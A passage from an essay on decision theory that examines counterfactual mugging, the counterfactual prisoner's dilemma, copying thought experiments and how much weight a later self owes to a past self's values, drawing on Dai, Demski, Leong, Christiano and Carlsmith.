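A follower of UDT accepts the loss in every row, because the prize is always larger. Someone who gives her past self's ranking 10 per cent weight accepts it only in the first row. If dying would be ten times as bad for her as losing a hand, the second row applies and she keeps her hand. Being willing to give Omega $100 is therefore weak evidence that a person accepts UDT, since giving her past self's ranking a little weight would lead her to do the same. Leong similarly thought that arguments from consistency might persuade someone to give up $100 but perhaps not to submit to torture.

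Other readers raised the stakes to killing fifteen people. One objection was that anyone who seemed to face that choice would be more likely to have gone mad than to have met Omega. The reply was to imagine a world in which everyone knows Omega and has often seen it keep its word. That removes the doubt about Omega, but it doesn't make the killing easier to accept. The fifteen victims also have claims of their own, which you can't waive by adopting a policy.

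### New information or new values?

Before the toss, a person could ask herself what to do if the coin landed tails, and her answer would be to pay. If she refuses once it has landed tails, she will probably explain that she has learned how it landed. This is an odd reason to refuse, because her earlier answer already assumed tails.

Demski compares her to someone going to the grocery store. If you set out and then hear that the store is closed, it is sensible to turn back, because you would have planned to stay at home if it was closed. It would be strange to plan on going *even if it was closed* and then turn back on hearing that it was. He thinks followers of CDT do something like this in the mugging.

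In a later online exchange, Dai raised the same puzzle about a person who believes that there is only one real world and cares only about that world. The person's later self knows everything the earlier self knew, and also how the coin landed, so it is hard to see why the earlier self should want to overrule the later one. Dai thought this would make more sense if the person's values had changed. Suppose that many possible worlds exist, and that at each moment the person cares only about the ones they might still be in. After the coin lands tails, they no longer care about the people in the worlds where it landed heads. The two selves then want different things, which explains why the earlier self would try to constrain the later one. But Dai found this a strange way for an altruist to care about others.

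His critic replied that the later self has different incentives because of what it knows, and that calling this a difference in values would be confusing. That seems right if there is only one real world. Before the toss, being willing to pay on tails gave her a chance at $10,000. Once the coin has landed tails, that chance is gone, and a person whose values haven't changed has no reason to pay. The shopper's case is different because nobody would have rewarded her for being willing to visit a closed store. If someone had offered her $10,000 when the store was open, provided she would also have gone when it was closed, her plan would no longer look strange.

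Whether the refuser's values have changed therefore depends partly on what probabilities are. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai lists four possibilities:

- Only one world is real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one it is.
- All possible worlds are real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one you are in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and probabilities measure how real each one is.
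- All possible worlds are real, and probabilities measure how much you care about each one.

He finds something arbitrary in all four, but leans towards the last, because people may have arbitrary values, whereas arbitrary beliefs need a justification. On that view, the one half that this morning's self assigned to heads was the share of its concern that went to worlds where the coin landed heads, not a guess about the coin. Someone who updates on tails and refuses to pay no longer cares about those worlds, which looks like a change in values.

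Whether valuing a past self gives a reason to pay depends on what probabilities are. If they are beliefs, counting a past self's desires while using today's beliefs gives no reason to pay, however much weight those desires get. If they are a kind of caring, the past self's concern for worlds where the coin landed heads was one of its desires. Anyone who gives past desires a weight of more than about 2 per cent should then pay, provided she thinks her act settles what happens in those worlds. On this second view, respecting what a past self wanted is nearly the same as deferring to its standpoint.

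This approach requires treating probabilities as only a matter of how much we care about different worlds, which many people will reject. One reader asked why, in that case, he shouldn't care only about worlds in which everything turns out the way he likes. The reply was that people don't in fact care that way. Someone who became convinced that all possible worlds are real would probably not put all her money into lottery tickets. That may be true, but we would also expect it if she still treated probabilities as beliefs.

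The refuser could also say that she always wanted money in the *actual* world, rather than caring about worlds as such. "Actual" works like "here", in that what it refers to depends on who uses it. Her preference is then indexical, so it can stay the same while applying to different worlds before and after the toss. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai writes that agents with indexical values would want to change them on reflection, and that UDT avoids this problem only by assuming that agents don't have such values. Humans seem to have them, and Dai lists what to do about this among the open questions.

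Dai no longer fully endorses UDT, though he still prefers it to any other specific theory he knows. If he follows something like it in the future, he expects to do so because he thinks it right at the time, not because he once committed himself to it.

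## Does ignoring what might have been ever fail by its own standard?

Someone who refuses to pay in the counterfactual mugging can say that she cares only about what actually happens, and that once the coin has landed tails, refusing leaves her $100 richer. A few days after his debate with Demski began, Leong published a case in which refusing seems to leave her with less money in the actual world, however the coin lands. LessWrong calls it the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma and credits both Leong and the contributor Cousin_it, who thought of it independently.

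### Omega asks either way

Omega, here a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin and tells you the result. If it is heads, Omega asks you for $100 and then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed tails and had Omega told you so. If it is tails, Omega does the same with heads and tails swapped. You have four possible policies:

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
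|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

The game combines two muggings. Paying only on tails has the same payoffs as paying in the original mugging, and paying only on heads has those payoffs with heads and tails swapped. If you pay on both, you collect the prize whichever way the coin lands, and it easily covers the $100.

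In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the two players are you after seeing heads and you after seeing tails. Suppose you have seen heads. If you would have paid on tails, you get $10,000 by refusing and $9,900 by paying. If you wouldn't have, you get nothing by refusing and lose $100 by paying. So you refuse if you take your other choice as given. You would reason the same way after seeing tails, so you end up with nothing on either result.

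Leong takes this to prove that considering only the observed branch can lose with certainty. Always paying beats never paying on both results, so his argument doesn't need to average over them and avoids the circularity he had accused Demski of. He concludes that we should evaluate policies instead of individual acts. Cousin_it added that there seemed to be no opposite case, in which an agent that ignores its counterfactual selves is certain to do better. We should expect this if Omega rewards what agents do and not how they reason. A policy that did worse on every result would also have a lower expected value, so an agent that chose policies by expected value would never pick it.

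But always paying isn't the best policy for each result, because if the coin lands heads, someone who pays only on tails does $100 better than someone who always pays. One of Leong's readers wanted to refuse after seeing heads while still being someone who would have paid on tails. Leong replied that a person who decides this after seeing the coin would have decided the same thing after seeing tails. Following the policy "refuse on the result I see and pay on the other" therefore means refusing on both. Omega also goes by what you would do on hearing "tails", not by what you intend about tails once you have heard "heads".

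### Paying for selfish reasons

Another reader agreed that you should pay, but denied that the reason involves counterfactual selves. If your choices on heads and tails match, paying on heads means that Omega has predicted you would pay on tails, so *you* get $10,000. A completely selfish person who cares only about the actual world can pay for that reason, just as she can take one box in Newcomb's problem. In the original mugging, she can no longer win the prize once the coin has landed tails. She can therefore pay in the new case and refuse in the old one without contradicting herself, and Leong conceded this.

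He still thought the case counted against a principle behind many refusals. Under this principle, any fact you know before you decide must be true in every outcome you compare, so someone who has seen heads should compare only outcomes in which the coin landed heads.

But the principle doesn't require her to refuse. She knows that the coin landed heads, but may not know what she would have done on tails. If she holds that choice fixed, refusing is better by $100. If she supposes that it would have matched her present one, paying gives her $9,900 and refusing gives her nothing. The coin lands heads in all of these outcomes. Leong accepted that his argument also needs the assumption that the two choices are independent. That assumption is mostly responsible for the loss, since someone who considers only the observed branch but treats her choices as linked gets the $9,900.

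A follower of CDT does hold the other choice fixed, because Omega's prediction doesn't depend causally on what she does now. She gets nothing, but she already gets much less than one-boxers in Newcomb's problem, and she can give the same answer here. Omega rewards a disposition, and given what it has predicted, refusing always leaves her $100 better off. If that answer satisfied her in Newcomb's problem, Leong's case gives her little reason to abandon it.

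Caring about her past self's welfare or desires gives her no more reason to pay here than it did in the mugging. If she defers to that self's standpoint, she should pay, but this changes her decision only if she wouldn't already pay out of self-interest.

### Does the link survive seeing the coin?

Leong returned to the case in *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* (2020) and wrote that agents who update on the coin get nothing. A commenter pointed out that this is true of agents who follow CDT, but that those who follow EDT can get $9,900 on either result if they believe their two choices are correlated strongly enough. Leong agreed.

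A weak correlation can be enough. Suppose a woman has seen heads, and that her paying would raise by d the probability that she would have paid on tails. Paying then adds d × $10,000 to her expected payout from Omega and costs her $100, so under EDT she should pay if d is above one percentage point.

This link holds even after she learns that the coin landed heads, because that doesn't tell her what Omega predicted she would do on tails. Paying is therefore still good news about money she hasn't yet received. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the link breaks once she has seen the million.

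The link does break if Omega hands out any prize before asking for the $100. A follower of EDT would keep her $100 even if she saw $10,000 on the table, and she would also keep it on tails. A perfect predictor would foresee this, so she would find the table empty and get nothing. Someone whose policy was to pay the $100 no matter what she saw would find the money there and leave with $9,900. In this version, deferring to the past standpoint changes what a follower of EDT does. But the case is so similar to the transparent boxes problem that anyone who takes both boxes there will probably refuse to pay here too.

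Leong and Cousin_it doubted that the choices had to be linked, because the counterfactual self sees a different result. The choices may not be linked, but the results differ only in name. The reader who defended selfish payment compared this to putting two identical deciders in rooms with different coloured walls, which shouldn't affect what they do. To choose differently, a person would need a reason to treat the word "heads" differently from the word "tails". Leong later agreed that an agent could know it would do the same thing on either result before knowing what it would do, and that paying would then bring it the prize.

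FDT's recommendation is less clear. According to *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, followers of FDT consider what would happen if it gave different advice to agents who had observed exactly what they have, while its advice to everyone else stayed the same. On this reading, someone who has seen heads treats the advice for tails as fixed, and so sees paying only as a loss of $100. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022) favours a version based on conditional probabilities, in which one procedure's output can be evidence about the output of a similar one. That version seems to support paying if the procedure's output on "heads" is good evidence about its output on "tails".

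### Different prices

Leong suggested getting around the link by making the case less symmetric, with Omega asking for $200 on tails instead of $100. An agent could then consistently pay $100 but refuse to pay $200. In practice, almost anyone who would pay $100 for $10,000 would also pay $200, so this hardly weakens the link.

The example works better if the two payments differ more. Suppose Omega asks for $100 on heads and $9,000 on tails. Always paying now gives $9,900 on heads and $1,000 on tails, so it still beats never paying, whichever way the coin lands. But after seeing tails, a follower of EDT pays only if d is above 90 percentage points. If she thinks it is 50, she refuses. If she can foresee this after seeing heads, she knows paying the $100 would bring her nothing, so she refuses then too. She ends up with nothing on either result, although always paying would have guaranteed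 her at least $1,000.

This version gives her a selfish reason to choose by policy, even if she doesn't believe her two choices are closely linked. After seeing tails, she could still object that the $9,000 doesn't buy her anything if what she would have done on heads is already settled, but that reasoning is what leaves her with nothing.

### When a certain loss is no mistake

A series of choices can guarantee a loss even though none of them is clearly wrong. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) discusses a case from Briggs (2010) in which scientists toss a fair coin on Sunday and offer Beauty a bet that wins her $15 on heads and loses her $15 on tails. They then put her to sleep, and wake her once if the coin landed heads and twice if it landed tails. She can't tell the awakenings apart. Each time she wakes, they offer her a bet that loses her $20 on heads and wins her $5 on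 tails. The actual stakes are slightly better for her than these round numbers, so that she isn't indifferent about betting. If she takes every bet, she loses about $5 however the coin landed.

When Beauty wakes, she may think tails twice as likely as heads, because tails leads to twice as many awakenings. As a follower of EDT, she also expects that if she accepts now, she accepts on both awakenings after tails. Together, these beliefs make the second bet look slightly worth taking. Believing that one's choices are linked earns the payer $9,900 in Leong's case, but here it helps to produce a certain loss.

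*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that Beauty should commit on Sunday to refusing the second bet if she can, and that if she can't, taking it later isn't a mistake just because the two bets together looked bad on Sunday. This reply is reasonable for Beauty, who sees no better option on waking, but it is less convincing in Leong's case. There, someone who has seen heads can regret being a person who refuses without returning to an earlier standpoint, because a person who pays would end up with $9,900 from the same coin toss.

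### Why the mugging is different

A distinction Demski had already drawn in *Two Types of Updatelessness* explains why the lesson doesn't carry over to the original mugging. In *all-upside* cases, ignoring what you have learned benefits you in the situation you are in, while in *mixed-upside* cases it benefits other possible selves. Leong classes his case as all-upside, but the mugging is mixed-upside. Demski notes that a decision theory can handle all-upside cases without recommending paying in mixed-upside ones.

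The past self's beliefs also matter more in the mugging than in Leong's case. In the mugging, a past self prefers paying only if it gave heads a probability above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. In Leong's case, a past self prefers always paying to never paying whatever probability it gave heads, although one that was more than about 99 per cent sure of heads would prefer paying only on tails to either. Leong therefore thinks the argument works when Omega uses the 10,000th digit of pi instead of a coin, since always paying gets $9,900 whether the digit is odd or even.

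In the same online discussion, someone tried to turn the original mugging into a certain gain as well. Before the toss, a payer could bet $5,050 on tails at even odds. If the coin landed heads, she would get $10,000 from Omega and lose $5,050. If it landed tails, she would win $5,050 and give Omega $100. Either way she would be $4,950 ahead. Leong objected that she would have to know about the mugging in advance, in which case she could commit herself to paying. The bet also doesn't make paying more attractive afterwards, because once she has won it she can keep all $5,050 by refusing Omega.

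Someone who takes Leong's case as a reason to choose by policy in every problem will pay in the mugging too. Leong thought it would be unprincipled to choose by policy only in cases like his. But Gauthier's test makes the same distinction, because it says a plan is worth completing only if you still do better than if you had never adopted it. Someone who pays in Leong's case passes this test however the coin lands, even when the price on tails is $9,000, while someone who pays in the mugging fails it if the coin lands tails. Gauthier's condition may be wrong, but it wasn't invented for Omega problems, and someone who accepts it can choose by policy in Leong's case and still refuse in the mugging.

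## What if one's concern narrows after one is copied?

In the desert case and the counterfactual mugging, the earlier and later selves both wanted money, so giving weight to what the earlier self wanted never gave anyone a reason to pay. But when one person becomes two, the later selves may no longer want what the earlier one did.

In the comments on his post *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai describes a machine that is about to turn an egoist into two people who both remember her life. One of them will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for herself and 2 units for the other. Before the copying, the egoist wants the chooser to pick the 2 units. But the chooser will also be an egoist, and by then she will see the other copy as someone else, so she will take the 1 unit. Dai concludes that the egoist would want to turn herself into some other kind of agent before the machine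 starts.

### A unit for oneself or two for the other

Suppose the original cares about each copy's pleasure as much as the chooser will care about her own. The original then prefers giving to keeping by 2 − 1 = 1 unit, and the chooser prefers keeping by 1. If the chooser gives the original's desires a weight of w, she should give the pleasure away when

w × 1 > (1 − w) × 1, that is, when w > 1/2.

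If the other copy would get k units instead of 2, the threshold is 1/k, so for 10 units any weight above 10 per cent is enough.

Here, unlike in the mugging, the chooser can use today's beliefs and know exactly which copy she is, and the original's desire still counts in favour of giving because it was about both people. Concern for the original's welfare is a weaker reason to give. The choice can't change how the original's life felt, though it might matter if her welfare includes getting what she wanted for her copies.

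The threshold of one half depends on full concern. If the original cared half as much about each copy, she would prefer giving by only half a unit, and the threshold would rise to two thirds. She would want the chooser to make the same choice in either case, so we can't use that preference to determine which threshold is right. We might learn more from how much discomfort she would accept today for her copies' sake.

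More than half is a lot of weight to give a concern one no longer has. The debt of gratitude Pettigrew describes could justify some of that weight, since both copies benefit from whatever the original gave up to stay healthy or get an education, and she didn't make those sacrifices for the chooser in particular. But it seems implausible that gratitude should count for more than everything the chooser now wants.

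### Was she only unsure which copy she would be?

One could reply that the original always cared about herself rather than about two people, but didn't know which copy she would become. With an even chance of being either, she could expect 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit if the chooser gives and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 if the chooser keeps. Once she finds out that she is the chooser, she can best satisfy the same desire by keeping the pleasure.

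On this reading, weight on past desires changes nothing, and the case works like the mugging. The chooser has a reason to give only if she defers to how the original *ranked* the two policies while still unsure who she would be. Since that ranking favoured giving by half a unit, it needs a weight of more than two thirds. The two readings compare as follows:

| Pleasure offered to the other copy | Weight needed on past desires, if the original cared fully about both | Weight needed on the old ranking, if she was unsure which she would be |
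|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 50% | 67% |
| 10 units | 10% | 18% |
| 100 units | 1% | 2% |

The reply assumes that there is a fact about which copy the original becomes, and *The I-Less Eye* tries to show that there isn't one. Its example is a society that allows a hundred instances of a person but leaves all the property to the original. You order 99 copies. If a machine makes them one at a time, you might think you have an even chance of still being the original after each step, so your chance of keeping your house is 0.5⁹⁹, or less than one in 10²⁹. If it makes them all at once, you might put the chance at 1 in 100. Both procedures produce the same hundred people, so it is hard to see what the two numbers could be estimates of.

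Several readers rejected the step-by-step calculation. One could avoid the conflict by giving each of the final hundred people an equal chance, regardless of how the machine made them. That is a sensible way to spread one's bets, but it doesn't show that there is anything to be unsure about. Parfit would say there isn't, since the original is related to each copy in every way that matters.

Another reader thought that a person stays with her original matter and can't wake up as the duplicate. If so, what the egoist wants beforehand depends on who chooses. If the duplicate chooses, she wants it to give, because she will receive the 2 units. If the original body chooses, she wants to keep the 1 unit, and she will still want that afterwards. Only the duplicate later disagrees with her, and on this view it merely seems to remember being her.

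Dai had used a harsher version of the case in a comment on *The I-Less Eye*. After the copying, somebody labels the two people A and B at random and gives A a button. If A pushes it, A will be tortured, and if she doesn't, B will be tortured for longer. Before the copying, you would prefer that A push it. Dai expects that no argument would get a human copy to push the button, but he thinks an ideally rational copy would, because refusing violates consistency over time. Such a copy would have to mind B's torture as much as her own.

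This verdict assumes that the earlier preference has authority over the later one, which DiGiovanni denies. On DiGiovanni's view, A may have moral reasons to push, but refusing isn't a mistake about her own interests.

Nesov questioned whether there is an earlier preference at all. He argued that people represent much of what they want as a wish for certain experiences in their own future, and that this representation breaks down when two future people will both remember having the wish. Dai replied that his case has the same structure as the mugging, where nobody gets copied, so the apparent change must come from updating on new information. Nesov answered that before a coin toss you know what you want for yourself on either result, but before a duplication you may not know what to want.

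If Nesov is right, Dai's egoist may have no settled desire that the chooser could weigh. Many people would be somewhat confused about the button, and being able to add up the hours of torture doesn't prove that they already cared about the total.

### Christiano and the bell

In a 2022 essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used copying to argue that most of what people call being updateless is keeping one's preferences constant. On his view, EDT and UDT agents can have the same idea of good reasoning and differ only in what they care about.

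In Paul's first example, he thinks at seven in the morning that there is an even chance a bell will ring at eight. If one version of him has to stub his toe, he doesn't mind whether it is the Paul who hears the bell or the Paul who doesn't. Once the bell has rung, he would much rather the pain went to the Paul in the world where it didn't ring.

The natural explanation is that he always cared about himself and has now learned what happened, so Christiano changes the example. Somebody copies him at seven and sends the copies to two different cities. Until eight, neither copy knows which city he is in, and neither cares which of them stubs his toe. At eight, a bell rings in only one of the cities, so each copy learns where he is and begins to care which of them stubs his toe. One could still say that each copy cared about himself all along and had been unsure which one he was. Christiano therefore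 considers the moment before the copying, when there is one Paul, who knows there will be two and cares about both. At some point between then and the bell, each copy comes to care about only one of the two.

One could still say that Paul always cared about whichever copy he was going to become. Christiano finds this unpersuasive because he sees no reason to think there is a fact about which copy that was. He regards the remaining dispute as one about words, over whether to say that Paul's preferences change or that they stay fixed on "the real me" and that phrase comes to mean someone else. In *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, part of an interview with Robert Wiblin, he similarly describes the whole disagreement over updatelessness as largely about which questions are interesting and how to use words such as "right".

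The two descriptions fit the same behaviour, but they have different implications for a copy who counts past desires while using today's beliefs. If Paul used to care about both people, his old desire gives the copy who hears the bell a reason to spare the other one, but if he always cared about "the real me", it doesn't. Christiano's examples therefore don't settle whether a person whose concern has narrowed owes anything to what she used to want, unless we can say which description is better. I think the first is, because before the copying Paul can fully state his wishes about both people without using the word "me" and without being ignorant of anything.

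Dai agrees that a difference in preferences explains much of why people find UDT strange, but he denies that the dispute is mostly about words. The egoist wants to be rid of her selfish preferences, he argues, so there is still a real question about what to do with them.

Not everyone's concern narrows when the bell rings. If both copies want money only to improve the world, either would pay $1 for the other to receive $2, before or after eight o'clock. If Dai's chooser wanted the units for a cause she shared with the other copy, she would gladly give them up. The case with a single city is less clear even for altruists, because they have to decide whether they still care about people in the world where the bell did something else. Christiano thinks there could be perfectly rational minds of both kinds.

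### Seeing an empty box

Christiano applies the idea to a strict version of the transparent boxes. The small box holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $10,000 in the big one only if it predicts that you would leave the small box *whatever you saw*. If you see that the big box is empty, and you care only about what you yourself will experience, you have a good case for taking the $1,000.

Before looking, you would have wanted to commit to leaving it. Someone who follows EDT could even have gained by not looking. Christiano's explanation is that looking changes what she wants. She used to care about all her possible selves in proportion to their probability, but once she sees the empty box, she stops caring about those who see a full one.

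One of his readers pointed out that if the person who sees an empty box leaves the small one, this only makes it more likely that there is someone who sees a full box. It doesn't make that person better off, because they would find $10,000 there anyway. It isn't obvious that someone who might have existed benefits from being more likely to exist, or would care about it. In Dai's case, the other copy exists whatever the chooser does, and the choice determines whether that copy is 2 units happier. This makes it a clearer example of one self losing what another gains.

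The preference account also doesn't explain everything these theories recommend. In a debate over FDT, a defender pointed to two prisoners who reason identically and each want only to go home as soon as possible. A prisoner who follows FDT stays silent because she expects her twin to do whatever she does, even if she doesn't care about her twin at all. The critic had meant his claim about preferences to cover only cases such as the Bomb, in which one copy makes itself worse off to benefit others. With that restriction, the claim is more plausible but can't fully explain FDT or UDT.

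### A creature whose values change at midnight

Christiano illustrates what a change in preferences does and doesn't imply with a creature that pursues a different goal each day. On Monday it wants to create art and beauty, on Tuesday it wants joy and happiness, and on Wednesday it wants something else. Human values seldom change this fast, but the creature isn't irrational to drop Monday's goal when Tuesday comes. On Monday it would like to prevent the change, but by Tuesday it has no special reason to go back to Monday's projects, even though it is made of the same cells.

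A creature whose concern has narrowed might still gain by cooperating with its other selves. Monday's creature and Tuesday's can't bargain in the ordinary way, because what happens on Tuesday has no effect on Monday. But if Monday's creature is good at predicting Tuesday's, it may prepare things for Tuesday only when it expects something in return. Tuesday's creature then has a reason to be the kind that repays. Tuesday's creature might also think that it reasons as Monday's did, so that being kind to Wednesday's creature would be evidence that Monday's was kind to it.

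An example with invented numbers shows when this fails. Suppose that on Monday the creature can give up 1 unit of art to build tools that will bring 5 units of joy on Tuesday. On Tuesday it can give up 1 unit of joy to make 5 units of art. It builds the tools only if it predicts that it will repay. If Tuesday's creature has to decide before opening the workshop, and repaying raises the probability that the tools are there by d, repaying is worth 5d − 1 units of joy under EDT, so it should repay if d is above 20 percentage points. But once it has seen the tools, repaying no longer makes it more likely that they are there. A follower of EDT would then not repay, because it would only lose 1 unit of joy.

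A reader made this objection to Christiano without the numbers, saying that arguments for repaying Monday's creature seem to work only for agents that follow UDT, don't yet know how helpful Monday's creature was, or care about worlds that don't appear to be real, perhaps because they suspect they are in a simulation. Christiano agreed. He had included the arguments only to head off a complaint from UDT supporters that the creature was working against itself.

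Giving weight to past desires leaves no such gap. Monday's creature wanted art for its own sake, and would have wanted it even if the tools had already been built. So a Tuesday creature that gives Monday's desires a weight of w should make the art when 5w is greater than 1 − w, that is, when w is above one sixth. This assumes that a unit of art mattered as much on Monday as a unit of joy does on Tuesday.

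### Stopping the change in advance

Dai asked Paul Christiano whether the Paul who cares about both copies should alter his brain, if he could, so that neither copy's concern ever narrows. Christiano thought he should. He was less sure about resisting changes of values in general, which he thought worth doing only if it requires giving up very little. But if your values are about to turn into either A or B by chance, he thought it worth giving something up to have them turn into a suitable mixture of the two instead.

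In Dai's example, suppose the egoist's two copies have woken up and don't yet know which of them will choose. Each can expect half a unit of pleasure if both will care only about themselves, but a whole unit if both will care about each other as much as themselves. They would therefore agree to care about each other equally, for purely selfish reasons. The original already cares about both copies equally, so she can bring about the arrangement they would agree to by keeping her current values.

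Another participant in these debates went further and called it irrational not to commit to caring about one's copies, comparing this to preferring a large reward next month to a small one next week, but taking the small one when it becomes available. The comparison works for the original, who can gain from a commitment, but it gives a copy no reason to care about other copies if the original made no commitment.

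There is also a moral objection to an earlier self fixing her later selves' values in advance. If they really are distinct agents, she is doing something like brainwashing other people into agreeing with her. A reader who raised this objection pointed out that helping people usually means helping them get what *they* care about, and that refusing them birth control to save them from sin doesn't count as help. Agents who habitually respect each other's preferences will also find it easier to cooperate.

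Christiano mostly accepted this objection. He thinks a creature with changing preferences should respect the values of its predecessors and successors much as it respects other people's, with perhaps a little more reason to because they are similar. He is inclined to be generous about the kinds of value change people have gone through over past millennia, partly because we could have been in their place, but cautious about sufficiently new kinds. He thought the objection has much less force in cases like the transparent boxes, because there the present self's values are already a fair compromise among the selves that might follow.

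That defence works best when all the later selves gain. Suppose that each of Dai's copies can choose between 1 unit for herself and 2 for the other. They get 1 each if both keep and 2 each if both give. The original could ensure that both give by fixing their values, but another of Christiano's readers argued that she wouldn't need to, because copies who follow EDT and are similar enough can both choose to give anyway. Here, each should give if doing so raises the probability that the other gives by more than 50 percentage points.

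In Dai's case the other copy has nothing to decide, so the chooser gets nothing back. Fixing her values takes 1 unit from her and gives 2 to someone else. The same reader thought that much of the gain from keeping one's values constant is a transfer like this, from selves well placed to help to selves well placed to receive help, and some of those selves will predictably lose. The reader still thought this "fine and good", and the original might agree, but it is harder to describe it as a compromise that the chooser has any reason to welcome once she knows which copy she is.

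Demski offers a way to draw this line in *Coherent Care*. He thinks of an agent as a set of decisions with a shared purpose, much as an animal's heart, teeth and skin all help keep it alive, and he holds that good advice shouldn't set those decisions against each other. By one test he considers, an agent works against itself if some other way of deciding would be better from the standpoint of at least one of its decisions and worse from the standpoint of none.

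Two copies who both keep their single unit fail the test, since both would be better off if both gave. Dai's lone chooser passes it, because giving makes her worse off by her own narrow values. But she fails it if we use the values the copies had before they knew which of them would choose, when both preferred giving. Demski allows that updating can be right if different decisions serve different enough purposes, so the lone chooser doesn't necessarily violate his principle. The principle doesn't settle whether the two copies still share a purpose, which is what she and the original disagree about.

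### Freezing or rewinding

An agent whose concern has already narrowed can't take advice meant for the original. In the post, Dai considers what such an agent should do, starting from three ways to design a selfish agent. The agent could care only about its own perceptions. It could have a detailed description of itself built in from the start, and care about whoever fits that description. Or it could begin by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

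Agents that care only about their perceptions and agents whose concern shrinks both refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging and would want to modify themselves. The agent with a built-in description is stable, but Dai points out that humans aren't born with one. Such an agent would also behave oddly for an egoist in his copying case. If the description covers the chooser's memories and character, it fits both copies equally well, so she would give the 2 units away.

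Nesov suggested that a person doesn't need a full description of herself, because she can point to herself instead. He compared this to a stored file location, which leads to different data on a different computer. That seems closer to how people think, and it explains why concern narrows after copying, since both copies wake up with the same pointer and it leads each of them to herself.

An AI whose concern shrinks would, by its own standards, *freeze* its values and allow no further change. The result depends on when it does this, since the original would freeze a concern for both copies, while the chooser would freeze a concern for only one. Dai thinks a human might instead decide she was wrong to let an observation change what she cared about, and *rewind* to her earlier values. Or she might keep her way of deciding, even though it is inconsistent, because she doesn't want to become too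 strange to herself. Dai doesn't choose between these options.

Rewinding is the most demanding way to honour a past self, since it replaces the present self's desires instead of weighing them. It is also hard to know how far back to rewind. An agent that rewinds to before its first observation cares about everyone again and isn't selfish at all. But this result follows from how the agent is designed, and real infants don't seem to start out as impartial altruists who lose interest in other people as they observe more.

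Christiano would keep his concern for both copies if he still had it, but he has no particular wish to restore values that have already changed. He thinks ordinary moral arguments and copies' reasons to cooperate are enough to make someone generous towards her copies even after her concern has narrowed. Dai's chooser could give the 2 units away without consulting the original if she values the other copy's pleasure more than half as much as her own.

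## Can a choice made now reach an earlier copy?

Dai's chooser can help the other copy in the ordinary way, by giving her the 2 units. When a predictor is involved, what a copy did last week can determine how much money the present self gets. Some people think the present self can influence what that earlier copy did, even though the copy seems out of reach because its actions are over.

### When does a prediction contain a copy?

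Some predictors can be accurate without running a copy of the participant. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and reading, and perhaps in how they tend to choose in Newcomb's problem. A predictor who knows which church people belong to, or which library books they borrowed, might be right 80 per cent of the time. EDT would then recommend taking one box, as it does whenever the accuracy is above 50.05 per cent. But the predictor hasn't run anything like the participant's own thinking, and Neal argues that the participant should take both boxes.

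Neal thinks near-perfect accuracy would require much more. A person's choice may depend on whether she recalls a certain memory, or on whether her pencil breaks during a calculation, so a predictor would have to simulate her thoughts and surroundings in detail. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a similar argument in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). You could base your choice on whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters, so he thinks a reliable predictor must have a simulation detailed enough to be another copy of you.

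Copying a person exactly may be impossible, since nobody can copy a quantum state without disturbing it, and we don't know whether thought depends on such fine detail. A program on an ordinary computer would be easy to copy. The argument also seems too strong for people who decided about the boxes years ago, because a predictor could foresee their choice without knowing anything about their childhood friends.

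### Carlsmith's twins

Carlsmith's main example in *Can you control the past?* is a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies. You are a deterministic computer program that wants money only for itself. Someone copies you perfectly and puts each copy in an identical simulated room. Each of you can either send the other $1 million or take $1,000.

A follower of CDT takes the $1,000. Suppose she is 99 per cent sure her twin will do the same. She then values taking the money at $11,000 and sending the million at $10,000, because she holds the twin's choice fixed. Carlsmith objects that if she sends the million, her twin will too, so she should expect $1 million from sending it, not $10,000. He finds it "totally crazy" to do anything else. If each room has a whiteboard, whatever she writes on hers will also appear on her twin's, and she would fail to make the boards differ even if offered $10 million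 to do it.

The twin doesn't have to choose at the same time as you. Suppose the copying happened on Monday and you choose on Friday. Your state on Monday already determined how you would respond to the inputs you receive on Friday. Someone could have run a spare copy with those inputs on Tuesday, and your choice on Friday settles what it did. In Carlsmith's view, you decide what was true all along without changing the past, since what the spare copy did on Tuesday never changes. He thinks that in a deterministic world this is also the most you can do about the future.

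The link may weaken if you know that your twin has already chosen. You would then have information that he didn't have, and Carlsmith notes that some people would reason differently because of it.

Carlsmith rules out the outcomes in which the twins choose differently because they are impossible, and one of his readers objected that one of the two remaining outcomes is impossible too. If the program is going to take the $1,000, then "if it had sent the million" describes a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. But the same is true of every choice a deterministic agent makes, including whether to have a sandwich. While you are deliberating, you know that the choices will match but not which matching outcome will happen, and that is enough for EDT to recommend sending the million. It is weaker support for saying that you *control* your twin, because that is a claim about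 what would have happened if you had chosen differently.

### Cooperating without caring

You don't have to value your twin to send him the million. Carlsmith would send it even if the copy's makers had changed the twin's values so that he only wanted to make paperclips, as long as the two choices were still closely enough linked.

Even a very weak link between two people's choices can be enough to change a decision under EDT. Neal applies the same payoffs to two embezzlers, Alice and Sue. Under EDT, Alice should send the million if doing so raises the probability that Sue sends one by more than 0.1 percentage points.

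A follower of CDT would also send the million, but only if she cared enough about her twin. If she values a dollar for the twin c times as much as a dollar for herself, she sends it when 1,000,000c exceeds 1,000, that is, when c is above 0.1 per cent. So either the link or a little concern for the twin is enough reason to send the million.

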